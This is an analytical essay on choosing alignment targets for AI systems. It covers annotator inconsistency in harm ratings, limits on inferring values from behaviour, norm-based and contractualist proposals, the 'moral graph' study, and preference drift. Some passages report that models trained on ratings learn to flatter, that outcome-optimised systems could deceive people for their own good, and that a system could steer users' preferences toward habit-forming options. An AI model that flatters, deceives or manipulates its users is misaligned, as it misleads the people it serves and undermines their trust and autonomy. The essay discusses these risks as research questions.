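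The narrower results are more convincing. In each of the other three PluriHarms pairs, the two prompts made the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

The 44 PRISM cases are the cleanest, because the same person had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand:

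| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Misreading the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection is a bad person, rated 63 and 85 |

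The researchers acknowledge that this sorting is interpretive. It also can't show how common each kind of answer is, because they looked only at inconsistent cases. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, where the lack of a stable preference hardly matters. Only four involved moral or political content.

Older research gives better evidence about such content. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when many people answered the same political question months apart, their answers changed almost at random. Psychologists have since found that people choose differently when they hear "90 percent survival" instead of "10 percent mortality", and that someone may choose A over B but rate B higher. The women in the prenatal study gave very different utilities by standard gamble than by marking a line. If people put their answers together from whatever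 a question brings to mind, they have no earlier, truer answer for a better question to uncover.

Random inconsistency in people's answers makes a population look more varied than it is, and the wording of a question can shift the average answer. If every participant reads the same slanted question, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted average.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive. A simpler explanation may be that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency would then favour strict annotators whether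 or not they judged better. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, but the result shows that a routine data-cleaning decision can change what a system treats as dangerous.

Repeating a question can't show whether annotators interpret it differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so the method that Saravanan and colleagues use to measure lasting disagreement would count this as a difference in values. A developer might then train two models when a clearer question would have been enough.

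### Separating values from mistakes

The same behaviour can fit different values, so a developer who ignores what people say and watches what they do may still misjudge what they value. Suppose Dana eats cake every evening. She may value cake more than her health, or she may value her health more but give in to temptation. She may even hate cake and always do the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The person's policy π is then

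p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any reward function R, some planner produces π, since a planner could ignore R and always output π. Watching Dana for longer doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They find three absurd explanations that are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself:

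- The person values nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational, and R gives 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational. R gives −1 to whatever they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

They argue that a reasonable account of Dana would be longer than any of these, because it has to describe her values and her weaknesses separately. Even a reasonable account can be matched by another of about the same length, in which she has exactly the opposite values and always does what serves them least.

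A system that chooses the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could serve that person very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the loss by regret, which is how much less reward the person gets than under the best possible policy. They apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever a system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Because behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, the system can't rule out that this is the person's actual one.

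Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot learn from any amount of observation. People make such assumptions constantly. For example, when a man searches every pocket for his keys, people assume he didn't want to lose them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which means people must share many of these assumptions.

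Surveys also require assumptions about the planner, because answering a question is behaviour too, and we have to assume that the answer is sincere and well judged. The Bradley–Terry model assumes, more specifically, that people make mistakes at random and make fewer of them as the difference between the options grows. This works if Dana gives in to temptation now and then, but if she gives in every evening, we would infer from the model that she prefers the cake.

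*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption makes it implausible that Dana is skilfully acting against her own wishes. It also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. If Dana spent a weekend choosing a diet but takes only seconds to order cake after work, the diet is better evidence of what she values.

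This reply adds a plausible assumption to observation, which isn't enough on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, explaining biases as good uses of limited computation, and expected it to be extremely difficult in practice. Still, their theorem is about what a system could infer with no assumptions about rationality, and nobody has to do without such assumptions. The practical question is how much a modest assumption leaves undetermined.

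Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount the future at an uneven rate. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Behavioural research suggests many people discount this way. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the policy that would be best for them.

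### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to following preferences even if researchers could measure them perfectly. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and it doesn't include the person's reasons. Two people may both prefer a blunt answer from a chatbot, one because she values honesty and the other because he is in a hurry. Knowing their reasons, we would predict different choices from them about whether to tell a grieving relative an unwelcome truth, even though their past choices are the same.

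Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always put their values on one scale. They describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. That person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good, and no utility function can represent this. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps, in which the person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then acts. A system that learned all three steps could detect when the weighing had failed and leave the choice to the person.

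They accept that a single reward function works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also argue that RLHF already does something other than satisfy annotators' preferences, because annotators mostly judge whether a response is helpful or follows instructions. Someone can recognise a helpful answer about tax law, for example, without wanting to read it. On this view, annotators' comparisons of responses are evidence about a standard for assistants, and the system should follow that standard.

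The standard an AI system should follow depends on its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what its user wants, and doesn't pretend to know which option is better when a choice is truly hard. It also puts a person's settled values ahead of a passing request, and refuses to help a user directly harm others. A self-driving car would have different norms, such as following the rules of the road.

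The choice of survey question also matters on this account. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The company has learned what its users would enjoy, but not whether they think the chatbot should write those stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto over this use, however large the majority in favor. A survey designer could at least ask separately what people want for themselves and what they think a system should do for everyone.

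Developers still need a source for the norms of a role. If they ask people what a good assistant would do, the answers can be as unstable as the ratings of harm, and people will disagree. Unlike numerical ratings, though, norms have the advantage of coming with reasons that others can challenge.

### Harmful preferences and a fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject preferences as a target for a different reason. They think even stable, well-measured preferences are often harmful. About 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly, and majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. A system that reproduced the distribution of the world's values would reproduce these views.

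Some of Kazeev and Phan's other evidence is weaker, because it describes behaviour or factual beliefs. They report that 54 percent of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services, and that 68 percent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain services. Someone can agree with that statement and still hate that it is true. Kazeev and Phan describe such practices as rational adaptations to bad institutions, and they worry that a system trained to help people adapt would make those institutions harder to change.

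Ratings also reward the wrong things in less dramatic cases. People say they want accurate and honest AI systems, but when they rate individual answers they tend to prefer those that agree with their own views, so models trained on these ratings learn to flatter.

Kazeev and Phan propose minimum requirements that no preference can override. The system should be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. If no answer meets all these conditions, it should refuse. They would judge each requirement by something other than approval. Developers could test accuracy with forecasting scores, competence by whether a business plan produced a working business, and honesty by whether the model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities.

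They don't allow the system to trade honesty for better results. A system optimized only for outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients are more likely to take it. Under the minimum standard they propose, the system may choose what to emphasize, as a tactful doctor does, but it may not invent anything. When a law requires it to withhold information, as Europe's "right to be forgotten" sometimes does, they would have it withhold as little as possible and, where legal, disclose the omission.

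Above the floor, they want systems to adapt to their users. Advice about old age should take account of how much a culture relies on family, and neither side of a dispute between growth and conservation is simply wrong. A system could therefore still use a learned distribution of values to settle many questions.

However, the floor doesn't settle some of the cases that motivate it. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so an assistant there could help a parent plan it without lying or breaking the law. It could accurately warn that the punishment harms children, but a parent who puts obedience first might accept the harm. A system that has to be accurate couldn't call homosexuality an illness, but it could still leave gay couples out of every story. Kazeev and Phan judge lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone, and an unjust law can meet that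 standard. To exclude these answers, a system needs some further commitment, perhaps to human rights, but people disagree about human rights too.

### Why preferences still matter

The doctors who recommended prenatal testing to every woman over 35 could have met Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard by being accurate, honest and within the law, and still have given many women the wrong advice, because they ignored differences in what the women wanted. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good outcome, so their proposal relies on preferences in cases like this.

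Respect for people is part of the reason to follow the preferences they report. When a decision mostly concerns someone's own life, overruling them for their own good treats them as unable to run it. Outsiders are also often wrong about what would be good for someone, and asking that person is the easiest way to find out.

Another reason is legitimacy. A person who loses a vote has more reason to accept the result than a person whom nobody asked. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. That shows a majority's approval isn't enough to make a rule just, but it doesn't show that designers may write the rules alone. They also argue that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to whichever annotators a company could afford to sample. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it is an argument for better sampling.

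Designers have their own blind spots, which can be harder to see in a list of principles than in a survey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also reject preferences as the target, warn that a single system meant to serve all of humanity would more likely produce "a tyranny of creator values". Kazeev and Phan concede that choosing external benchmarks is a decision made from within a particular tradition. They want developers to publish the floor and the reasons for it, and to let affected communities challenge it. This would help if a successful challenge could change the floor.

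These arguments support preferences about one's own life much more strongly than preferences about how others should live. A woman's attitude to miscarriage, rather than her neighbour's, should decide which test she has, and a million neighbours who agree with each other don't have a much better claim than one. The distribution of people's preferences is most useful when their interests in a shared decision conflict, as in choosing a hospital site, and each option is acceptable in itself.

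### Extrapolated preferences

Several proposals would have an AI system follow people's more considered values instead of the preferences they report. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed following humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.

Suppose that A, B and C in the running example are hospital sites, and that twenty of the sixty people who favour A do so only because they don't know that a railway station planned beside it has been cancelled. If these twenty would otherwise rank the sites as the forty people who favour C do, correcting their mistake leaves forty people for A and sixty for C, so C wins.

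Extrapolation requires both correcting people's factual errors and predicting how they would change after long reflection. The prediction is harder, and the outcome may depend on which arguments people hear first. The forty who still prefer A might never change their minds. Yudkowsky's definition covers only wishes that converge, so a designer would again need a rule for combining utilities when they don't.

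Nobody could check a prediction of what idealised people would want, because there are no such people to ask. Kazeev and Phan add that a system following these extrapolated wishes would be free to deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve. They prefer to require honesty directly, since developers can test for it now.

### The moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) calls for an alignment target that people can inspect. It defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, for reasons beyond getting the immediate task done. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, looking for somewhere you can talk intimately expresses a value, while checking that it's open only helps you get the task done.

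They tried their method on 500 Americans who matched the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three situations: a Christian girl asking a chatbot whether to have an abortion, a parent asking about a ten-year-old who won't do homework, or someone asking for a description of the weapons used in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what to consider when answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what had mattered to them. Each interview produced a short "values card". One person might want the answer to help the girl make her own choice, and another might want it to help her find people with more life experience to talk to.

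GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants voted on whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers picked the leading values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. It counts indirect support, so if people judge value A wiser than value B, and value C wiser than A, the votes for A also help C.

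The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended with a values card. About 89 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value had a fair position in the graph. Sixty conversations came from people who had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose towards the top of the ranking as the researchers added more votes, though it slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the method can find expertise without deciding in advance who the experts are, which is encouraging, although the example covers only one value.

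The stories are a weak point because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have approved of a persuasive story rather than the change itself, and the researchers acknowledge this risk of bias. It would be useful to test whether people also approve of equally persuasive stories about the opposite changes.

When participants chose values that suited their own question, they picked cards written for other questions about as often (38.3 percent of the time) as cards written for their own (38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply beyond the situations they came from. But a value that fits advice about abortion and about unfinished homework equally well may be too general to guide either.

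The graph avoids averaging, but it still depends on majority votes about which value is wiser, and therefore on who votes. Klingefjord and colleagues left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, which they say happened about 4 percent of the time, and ignored one small cycle in which the arrows led back to where they started. For disputes like these, they suggest separate models for different people or an ordinary vote. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants approved a description of values without seeing how a system would apply them.

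### Principles that people could accept

Another approach is to look for rules that people with different values could all accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their version contractualist, after the philosophical tradition that bases moral rules on agreement. They argue that people will probably never agree on one scale for ranking all outcomes, and credit Gabriel and Keeling with a similar argument. But people who disagree about religion may still agree that a chatbot shouldn't try to convert anyone without being asked. They can accept that rule without weighing a believer's satisfaction against an atheist's.

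People disagree about what makes an agreement fair. On one view, everyone must gain compared with a fair starting point. It works like the zero in Nash welfare, so moving it can change which agreement counts as fair. On another view, each person must get a justification that they couldn't reasonably reject, and somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable. Kazeev and Phan worry that if the parties to a negotiation accept bribery or discrimination, the agreement could endorse them.

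When people don't agree and a system barely affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each group run its own. They also suggest following rules that people would hypothetically accept, which makes negotiation take less effort but brings back the problem of predicting what people would say. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, and hope that the parties will at least settle on minimum safety standards. Such standards may be enough for a weapons request, where almost everyone wants some limit, but they won't settle which of two hospital sites to choose.

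### Preferences that change

Anyone using these approaches has to decide which point in a person's life to take their preferences from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several ways that preferences change. People learn facts, reflect, or take up an art form to appreciate it better. They also adapt to what is available, so someone who has lived under oppression may stop wanting what they can't have. If a person's preferences change because they have learned something, a system can reasonably follow the new ones. In other cases, neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed, and there has to be some other reason to favour one.

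The problem becomes harder when the system causes the change. Suppose that it always gives the hundred people A, and that each year 5 percent of those who prefer C get used to A and adopt the first group's utilities. After ten years, about 76 people would prefer A, and a new survey would seem to confirm that the system was right from the start. But if it had given everyone C, and people had got used to C at the same rate, about 64 would now prefer C, so the system's choice would determine which option the majority ends up preferring.

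Updating the distribution more often doesn't solve the problem of an AI system changing the values it is meant to follow. Freedman's method adds new jurors so that a language model can keep up with changing values, but the method would also follow changes the model had caused. A distribution fitted only once has the same effect more slowly, because the people it describes adapt to the system while the system stays the same.

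A system that tries to maximise future satisfaction has an even worse incentive. Suppose that C is habit-forming, so that 20 percent of those who prefer A switch each year if they get C. After ten years, about 94 people would prefer C, giving it an average utility of 0.94, compared with 0.76 for A under the slower rate of change. The system would choose C, which only 40 people originally wanted, because C changes people's preferences faster. Always following people's original preferences would avoid this, but it would also ignore everything they later learned.

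Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as a system pushing someone into situations where their choices serve their own values badly. This fits the intuition that habit-forming products manipulate people. But applying the definition requires knowing the person's values apart from their behaviour, which takes the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows is unavoidable.

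Developers could still measure how much a system influences its users' preferences. They could compare users with similar people who hadn't used it, keep the original survey, and ask people whose answers had changed whether they were glad of the change. Someone who has learned to love opera will probably say yes. Someone who has adapted to having very few choices may also say yes, so approval alone can't show that the change was good.
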